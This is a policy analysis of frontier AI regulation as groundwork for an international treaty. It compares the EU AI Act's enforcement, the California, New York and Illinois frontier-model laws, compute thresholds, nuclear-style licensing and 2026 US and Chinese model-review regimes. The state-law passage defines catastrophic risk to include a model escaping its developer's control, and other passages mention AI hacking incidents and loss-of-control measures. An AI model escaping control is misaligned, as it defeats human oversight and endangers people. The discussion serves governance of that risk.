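Progress since then has been slow. Marcelin reported that in March 2026 the Commission listed contact points for eight of the 27 states. By 17 June, nine states had named both kinds of authority, 12 had partly done so and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

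Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July (Techkoll, *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll*, 2026). If it named both authorities, as the government's draft did, the total rose to at least ten, a year after the deadline. The number may be somewhat higher in December, since Poland's bill, for example, had already passed the lower house in June.

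The count also depends on what counts as naming an authority. The Future of Life Institute includes Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law gave the job to the Danish Agency for Digital Government. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor. The 2025 law may cover only part of the Act. A treaty organisation that only asked parties whether they had a national authority could get equally misleading answers.

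The states that did act chose very different designs. Cyprus gave all responsibility to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Spain set up a new AI agency. Pinto found that five countries had planned to leave out their data protection authorities, while France gave its authority a role in 15 areas of AI use. Specialised bodies may understand their sectors better, but they can also interpret the same clause differently.

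Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine and companies to label deepfakes. Three days before these rules took effect, the Austrian opposition party Grüne (2026) complained that nobody in Austria could enforce them. Italy, where the same rules apply, had named its authorities in 2025. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, the legal scholar Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that enforcement is now a bigger test of the single market than differences between national rules.

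### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The absence of these authorities has probably done less harm than it could have, because many of the rules they are supposed to enforce do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission had justified the proposal by citing implementation problems that companies and others reported in 2025.

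| Rules | When they apply after the Omnibus | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Commission |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 | National authorities |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems; from 2 December 2026 for those already on sale | National authorities |
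| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 | National authorities |

The timetable for the model duties did not change. The delay for high-risk systems applied to every member state, including those, such as Finland, that had passed their laws and named their authorities. The delay kept the rules uniform, but it also postponed protection that some countries were closer to being ready to provide.

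### Floor or ceiling

The Act is mostly a maximum harmonisation law. According to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. For example, a state may give workers more protection when employers use AI.

A ceiling appeals to companies because a developer can prepare one evaluation and one set of documents for all 27 countries, without worrying that a national parliament will add another test. Small developers gain the most, since they cannot afford a legal team for each market.

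Supporters also argue that a common rule stops states from competing for developers by loosening their rules. A floor partly prevents this too, but a state with a stricter reporting threshold than the floor requires may drop to the minimum if a developer threatens to move. If the rule is identical everywhere, the state has no stricter threshold to give up. But it could still offer weak enforcement, which a ceiling does not prevent.

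The main objection to a ceiling is that a mistake in it applies everywhere. If 10²⁵ FLOP is too high, no member state can try a lower threshold and show that it works better. The EU has reduced this problem by letting the Commission amend the threshold without a new act of parliament and designate dangerous models below it. But a national authority that discovers a new danger in a model can only ask the Commission to use these powers, so any delay by the Commission affects all 27 countries. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's AI hacking incidents that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

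Minimum harmonisation lets countries experiment. CSIS describes American states as laboratories for AI law, where the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones passed. It argues that a federal law could build on what the states learned. The Trump administration sees the same laws as a burdensome patchwork and wants federal rules to override them. Both descriptions are partly right. CSIS found that the state laws are broadly similar in what they require of developers but differ in which developers, models and harms they cover, so a developer has to work out state by state whether it has any duties.

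An AI treaty could use both approaches. Identical rules make most sense for definitions, the method of counting training compute and the contents of reports. A state that counts FLOP in its own way gains no safety and makes it harder to compare a developer's report with a compute operator's record from another country. The deadline for a report should also be the same, unless a state has a good reason to set an earlier one.

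A floor works better where one state can protect people more without weakening protection elsewhere. It seems to suit rules on security against theft, the depth of model evaluations and protection for employees who report dangers. The compute threshold could also be a floor, as long as all countries count compute the same way. If one country started at 10²⁴ FLOP, developers might have to send a few more reports, but the other parties could keep their own threshold. Bans are harder to set as a floor, because developers can respond to a ban in one country by training in another.

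Dangers that nobody foresaw need separate treatment. The Act lets a national authority provisionally take a risky AI system off its own market and tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object. A treaty could give every party a similar emergency power over models, with a time limit and a duty to share the evidence. That would answer much of the objection to a ceiling on national rules without creating permanent extra rules in each country.

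### What a treaty would lack

Much of the EU's uniformity comes from legal rules that a treaty would not have. For example, EU regulations apply directly in member states, and under the principle of direct effect, people and companies can rely on EU law in national courts. Companies in Austria therefore had to label deepfakes even though the country had failed to name an authority. Under an ordinary treaty, they might have had no such duty until the Austrian parliament passed a law.

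A treaty would also have no equivalent of the European Commission, which can classify models, question developers and remove a model from 27 markets. The coalition body in MIRI's draft comes closest, but most governments would be reluctant to accept one. The EU's data protection regulation may be a more realistic comparison. Marcelin notes that national authorities enforce it and must cooperate in cross-border cases, and that a European board can issue guidance.

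The Court of Justice would be the hardest to replace. National courts can ask it what an EU rule means, and its answer holds in every member state. The Commission can also take a government to the court, which can eventually impose financial penalties. The Commission's *June infringements package* includes a decision to refer Slovenia to the court for failing to protect enough marine habitat for a seabird, in a case with a 2021 file number. An international court can usually hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

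Five years would be far too long for a dispute over a frontier model. The Commission warned in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* that it might open proceedings against states without an authority, but several still had none a year after the deadline. A treaty could instead require each state to pass the law and set up the authority before receiving any benefits. Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to states without a certified regulator would work this way, and it would give governments a reason to settle disputes over which agency should be the regulator.

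## Three US state laws on the same companies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, although no treaty or federal statute required them to. The three laws are worded much alike and cover largely the same few developers. The legislatures achieved this mostly by copying one another, without the shared institutions that keep the EU's rules uniform.

### Who must do what

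The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into several rounds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition almost word for word.

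The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

All three laws define that risk identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

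| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
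| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Each law centres on a safety framework. In it, a large developer must explain, among other things, how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must publish the framework, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and review it every year.

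The laws let each developer decide which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are enough, but all three allow a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. A company that makes demanding promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. A developer that wanted to drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would not need anyone's consent, but would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

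This limits what a treaty could gain from the four measures CSIS found in every framework it compared. Parties that adopted only those four would get similar documents from every developer, but the safeguards they describe could differ a great deal.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), reports that Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report. The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

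Some developers would accept stricter rules than California and New York impose. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage an independent evaluator to review its evaluations and risk reports and publish the review.

### How the laws came to match

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending act replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect" because other legislatures moved quickly towards the less controversial version once California had settled on it.

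That version was already a compromise. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. New York copied the result, including these concessions. Illinois copied most of the same text but added audits back, treating California's law as a minimum.

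The three laws omit two measures that earlier bills contained. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on operators of computing clusters. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The three laws also do not require a developer to announce a training run or report how much compute it used. New York and Illinois do require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, but this is closer to a company register than to a licence. A treaty on training would have to add its most important duties to the text these laws share.

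The laws also differ in smaller ways that could matter. New York exempts academic research at its universities. California and New York cover a developer that "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois omits those words, so it is less clear whether its law applies before a training run is complete. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the other two states give them 72 hours. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's act does not.

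Lawyers disagree on how to describe the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. For a large developer, the first description seems more accurate. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier companies will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Doing so is easy under these laws because a company can meet New York's deadline and Illinois's audit rule without breaking California's law. It would be much harder if one law forbade what another required.

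### Accepting another regime's rules

All three laws allow a developer to comply with a federal standard instead of the state's own rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated standard. It complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard, and violates California law if it doesn't.

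This could give legal force to voluntary guidance, because a developer that opts in becomes liable for ignoring it. It also protects California, because the office must withdraw the designation if the federal government later weakens its standard.

New York's clause is nearly the same, but developers must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. Under the "Interoperability" section of the Illinois act, a federal standard can substitute for the whole act, but only if it also addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires equivalent outside audits. A federal reporting law without audits might therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. The Illinois act contains employee protections, but it doesn't require the federal standard to have equivalent ones. A developer could therefore argue that following the federal standard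 excused it from the state's employee protections, even though nobody had compared them with the federal rules.

A treaty could apply the same method between countries. A developer would report to the national authority of its home country, which would pass copies to the other parties. They would accept the report as meeting their own rules. This would give companies much of the convenience of maximum harmonisation while leaving each country free to write its own statute. Each party should keep the right, as California does, to treat a breach of the recognised standard as a breach of its own law. Otherwise a developer could avoid enforcement everywhere by choosing a home country that rarely enforced its rules.

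Someone would also have to decide whether two laws were equivalent. If each government judged its allies' laws for itself, trade and diplomacy would probably influence the decision. The certification body proposed by Trager and colleagues could make these decisions, provided it looked at how each law was enforced as well as its text.

Another Illinois bill shows how recognition can go wrong. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the bill's synopsis, a developer would count as meeting these requirements if it agreed to be bound by EU safety rules. A developer could agree to those rules without following them, so a treaty should recognise only compliance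 that an authority can check.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under federal pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides the laws of US states. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. CSIS also describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have imposed federal duties much like those in the state laws and pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. Congress had not enacted it by early December.

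Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national market. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, say that the Constitution limits how much a state may burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted. In their view, states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the national market to Congress. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in lighter regulation. The president's order adds that 50 different regimes would burden start-ups in particular. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* replies that US states have led on AI legislation for five years, citing SB 53, in force since January 2026, as an example.

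The argument about start-ups is weak against these three laws, because the revenue test exempts small companies from the framework and audit duties. The evidence for a wider patchwork of state laws is mixed. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reviewed state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and concluded that they express a growing consensus that could serve as a template for a federal law. The case for a single federal rule is stronger when considering future changes, since the three legislatures need not make the same amendments. California and Illinois apply this reasoning within their own borders by preventing cities from making their own rules for frontier developers.

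The United States, not California, would be the party to a treaty. In implementing the treaty, Congress could leave stricter state laws in place if the treaty set minimum requirements, but would have to override them if it set maximum ones. The worst outcome for a treaty would be a federal law that removed the state duties without replacing them, leaving American developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

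### When the number goes out of date

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In many cases the figure was "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The commenter adds that, according to a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which the state laws also count.

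A Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under any of the three laws, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for it, apply its framework to it or report a critical incident involving it. The company itself is probably still covered. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. But none of the laws would cover a rival that kept all its models below 10²⁶, however capable those models were.

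The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models than one of 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS, estimated in May 2026 that three notable models were above 10²⁶ and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Because these are outside estimates, an authority that relied on them could misclassify a model. It would need figures from the developer and a way to check them.

The 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about tenfold in two years. The Council of Europe's AI convention has already waited longer than that to enter into force. If a frontier AI treaty fixed a number and took as long, its threshold would start out about ten times too high for the abilities its drafters had in mind. Belfield's plan to raise the threshold over time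 also looks less attractive if developers can advance the frontier with less compute than the starting figure.

backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The problem is serious, but it does not make monitoring useless. Suppose a frontier model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10,000 chips at the speed used earlier, the run would last about 35 days, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size. The more immediate problem is legal, because a treaty that started at 10²⁶ would not require anyone to report the run.

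### Alternatives to a fixed number

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. Moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of progress at the threefold rate, after which the treaty would have the same problem again. The lower threshold would also cover more models that are well behind the frontier, but that matters little if their developers only have to send a short report.

A revenue threshold does not go out of date as training methods improve, and authorities can check revenue in a company's accounts. But it would miss a government laboratory, or a start-up with billions from investors but few sales. In the three state laws it can only narrow coverage, because a developer must also pass the compute threshold. Spending on compute may be a better test. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover a developer that spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the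 previous 12 months, and over $5 million on the model in question. This would catch a company that paid for hundreds of experiments and then trained an efficient final model. Countries would need a common way to price compute, because a company that owns its chips pays no market rent.

A threshold based on ability would come closer to what governments are worried about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast a model's strength. But it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability. Tests of dangerous abilities are a more direct measure, but their results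 come too late to trigger a report before training.

This is why compute remains useful as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to decide which models need notification and closer study, then using evaluations to help choose safeguards. It also says that regulators should update the thresholds and add other measures. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators liked compute because, while bigger pretraining runs drove progress, governments could track the resources and roughly predict a new model's capabilities. That prediction is now less reliable, but a developer can still estimate its compute before training starts, when there are no test results yet.

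A treaty could put the number in an annex that its members can revise without renegotiating the rest. California has a weak version of this. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only make recommendations. The review must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. Even if California's legislature followed the recommendations, New York and Illinois would stay at 10²⁶ until they changed their own laws.

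The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have allowed faster changes by having a state agency set the compute figure from 2027. A treaty annex could work similarly if each national statute referred to the annex's current number instead of copying it. Some parliaments would dislike giving an international body this power, and developers would need warning before a change. The treaty could address both concerns by limiting the size of each revision and setting a notice period.

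An annex works best with a second trigger. A treaty could use spending on compute to decide which companies need a safety framework, and the number in the annex to decide which training runs they must report. National authorities would also need the power, as the European Commission has, to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, since even a yearly revision of the threshold could come too late.

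## Licensing and the independence of the regulator

California, New York and Illinois let developers train and release frontier models without permission. Nuclear power stations, by contrast, need a licence almost everywhere, and the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges its parties to require one. The convention leaves detailed safety standards to each country, but it lists what every party's law must contain and what kind of regulator must apply it. An AI treaty would have to do much the same.

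### What the nuclear convention requires

Article 7 requires each party to set safety rules for nuclear installations, establish a licensing system, and forbid anyone to operate an installation without a licence. The law must also provide for inspections to check whether operators follow the rules and the terms of their licences. If they don't, the regulator must be able to act, for example by suspending, changing or revoking the licence.

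The convention's definition of a licence covers siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. For a frontier model, the corresponding stages might be planning a training run, carrying it out, using the model inside the company and releasing it. An AI treaty that required "licensing" without specifying the stages would let each party choose which ones to license, so a developer could train without permission in a country that licensed only sales.

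Under Article 9, the licence holder keeps the main responsibility for safety. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, so that a developer could not use its licence as an excuse for harm.

Article 8 requires each party to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each party must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. An official whose ministry wants more nuclear power has a reason to overlook a fault that would close a plant. The convention does not define "adequate" or "effective", so each government is the first to judge whether its own regulator meets these standards.

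### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan accepted the convention in 1995. From 2001 its main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry also promoted nuclear power, and its officials moved between regulation and promotion during their careers. In 2007 NISA asked a power company to arrange favourable questions at a public meeting about one of the company's plants. An IAEA team that reviewed NISA that year nevertheless judged it effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch.

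On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO and the nuclear safety regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power, but NISA had not made TEPCO fix this. The commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise. A separate government-appointed inquiry called for a more independent regulator.

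Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in September 2012. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law barred its staff from going back to posts that promote nuclear energy, with some exceptions in the first five years. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 plant.

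The convention had done little to force this change. Parties must report on how they apply it and answer one another's questions at meetings held at least every three years, a process that the IAEA (2024) describes as peer review. The debates are confidential, and the parties must adopt the public summary by consensus, so a country under criticism has a say in the wording. If parties disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 requires them only to consult. They cannot fine a country, send inspectors under the convention or withhold a benefit.

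The weak wording of Article 8 also helped Japan keep its arrangement for so long. It lets a government claim to have separated two functions by giving them to different offices under the same minister. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a separate body with its own budget, whose head does not answer to a minister responsible for promoting AI.

### American model reviews in 2026

The United States has begun to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not have created a permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

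On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Export controls can restrict who gets access to a technology, but a company that sells to the public may not know its customers' nationalities. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

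By then the government had also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would initially offer the new models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the case as a sign that Anthropic had not been singled out.

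The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also described the system as de facto licensing. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore could not look up what they had to show about their models, and outsiders could not check whether the government treated developers alike.

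The White House has continued to make new demands. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits.

### What a treaty clause would have changed

If the United States had already joined an AI treaty with clauses like Articles 7 and 8, Congress would have had to pass a licensing law before June, with safety requirements and a regulator to apply them. To withdraw the Anthropic models, the regulator would have suspended their licences for breaking a requirement or licence condition, and officials would not have needed to adapt an export law.

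The regulator would probably also have had to sit outside the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and, since 2025, exports of American AI in particular. The department's position is uncomfortably similar to that of the Japanese ministry that ran NISA, although NISA was too lenient with TEPCO, while the department restricted the AI companies in June. A department that both promotes and regulates an industry could be too lenient or too strict, depending on what its political leaders wanted at the time.

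A clause copied from the nuclear convention would still have left problems, because the convention does not require a regulator to publish its tests, give reasons, decide by a deadline or let a company appeal. The convention also separates the regulator only from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, so a president who disliked a particular company could still put pressure on a regulator that met this test.

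An AI treaty should therefore add those procedural duties. It could also require that the head of the regulator serve a fixed term and be removable only for misconduct or incapacity. Some countries could easily enact these protections, but in the United States the Constitution may limit how far Congress can protect such an official from the president. Written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would be more realistic safeguards there.

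### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three proposals to replace the informal system with law, but none has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
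|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Permission | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Approval needed before each release | No routine approval; the government can block dangerous models |
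| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Not specified in the comparison | No |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the nuclear model because it would forbid release without approval. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of what a company does, since its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. It would let CAISI, currently the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

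The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. Jacobs describes it as a floor rather than a ceiling, so American law would continue to work by minimum harmonisation.

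The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has the most detailed published rules on emergencies. Trahan released a revised summary in November. Under the July version, if the Commerce Secretary made a preliminary finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict its development, internal use or release for 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue beyond that only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

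Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period. Under such an order, though, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a list of conditions to meet. The July text would also have made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The department might still have been able to use export controls for some other stated reason.

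None of the proposals does well on separation. They all place the regulator in the Commerce Department. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge, who would license the verification organisations, not the developers. The largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations, which would give the verifier a commercial reason to keep its client happy. The bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry, which seems a sensible check but would only reveal a loss of independence, not prevent it.

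### Registration in China

China already requires prior approval for many public AI services. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally only a filing, but in practice providers wait for the regulator to accept it before launching.

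The assessment follows a technical standard issued in 2024, under which providers check samples of their training data and test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. Many of the forbidden topics are political. Officials can also run their own tests. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, so prior approval has not prevented a large domestic industry from growing.

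The Chinese system is still poorly suited to a treaty on frontier training because it exempts research and internal use. This leaves much the same gap as the EU's AI Act for models that a developer trains but does not offer to the public. The American reviews in June also covered only models that were ready for customers.

China also shows why separation from industry is not enough to make a regulator independent. The Cyberspace Administration is not the main ministry for promoting AI, but it works closely with the Communist Party and is responsible for controlling political content. This arrangement would largely satisfy an AI treaty that copied Article 8. If the parties wanted licences to concern safety alone, they would have to list the permitted grounds for refusing one, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or inadequate protection against theft. China would probably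 keep its content rules in a separate law, which the treaty would not need to cover.

### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing worry first about delay. RANE warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Even a month's wait matters because a leading model may lose its lead within weeks. Japan's experience suggests that an independent regulator can be very slow. Its nuclear regulator took nine years to decide on the operator's application for the Tsuruga 2 reactor, partly because the operator had altered geological data.

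In 2024, Belfield responded to the concern that licensing would be burdensome. He expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and noted that they already planned the runs carefully and assessed the risks. Developers still plan their runs carefully, but they now release models much more often. A regulator could cope by licensing a family of models together and asking for a new review only after a substantial change. The law should also set a deadline for decisions, perhaps 30 days, which the regulator could extend only by giving reasons. Automatic approval after the deadline would be risky, because a developer could then gain by answering questions slowly.

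The shortage of reliable tests is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points out that evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors do not yet exist in the form that federal plans assume, and it expects them to take years to build. A legislature could start with requirements that officials can already check, such as security against theft, and add tests of dangerous abilities as they improve. The institute's main worry is that existing duties under state law will be abolished in the meantime, and a legislature should avoid doing this.

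Licensing can also entrench large companies. A firm with a hundred lawyers can handle an application more easily than a start-up can, and once licensed it may welcome rules that keep others out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by requiring outside verification only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. That threshold works for a rule about risk management, but a licensing law would still need to cover a small developer with a dangerous model. For such firms, free evaluations and help with applications would be better than an exemption.

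Large companies may also influence the law itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic has also supported some demanding rules, such as outside evaluation. A regulator that depended on developers for expertise would struggle to judge which of their suggestions were self-serving.

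The most serious objection to licensing is that governments will use it for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to cut off a company's revenue can extract concessions. These might begin with reasonable safety demands and end with control over what models may say, as in China. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June withdrawal was partly retaliation, since the administration had been fighting with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The motive is unproven, but the secrecy of the process makes the suspicion hard to dismiss.

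The June events also weaken this objection, because the government had that leverage without a licensing law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that the voluntary order would amount to involuntary pre-approval. Axios's *AI+ Government* newsletter describes the result as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. A statute with fixed grounds, written reasons and appeals would give officials less room for favouritism than they have now. In a country whose courts cannot overrule the government, those safeguards would offer much less protection, and a treaty duty to license could strengthen political control.

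### What "adequately resourced" could mean

The convention's phrase "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources" would be nearly useless in an AI treaty unless the parties agreed how to measure adequacy. The number of staff is the easiest place to start, and it should depend on the regulator's workload. A party can estimate how many staff it needs by multiplying the number of reviews a year by the person-days each takes, then dividing by the days one person works in a year.

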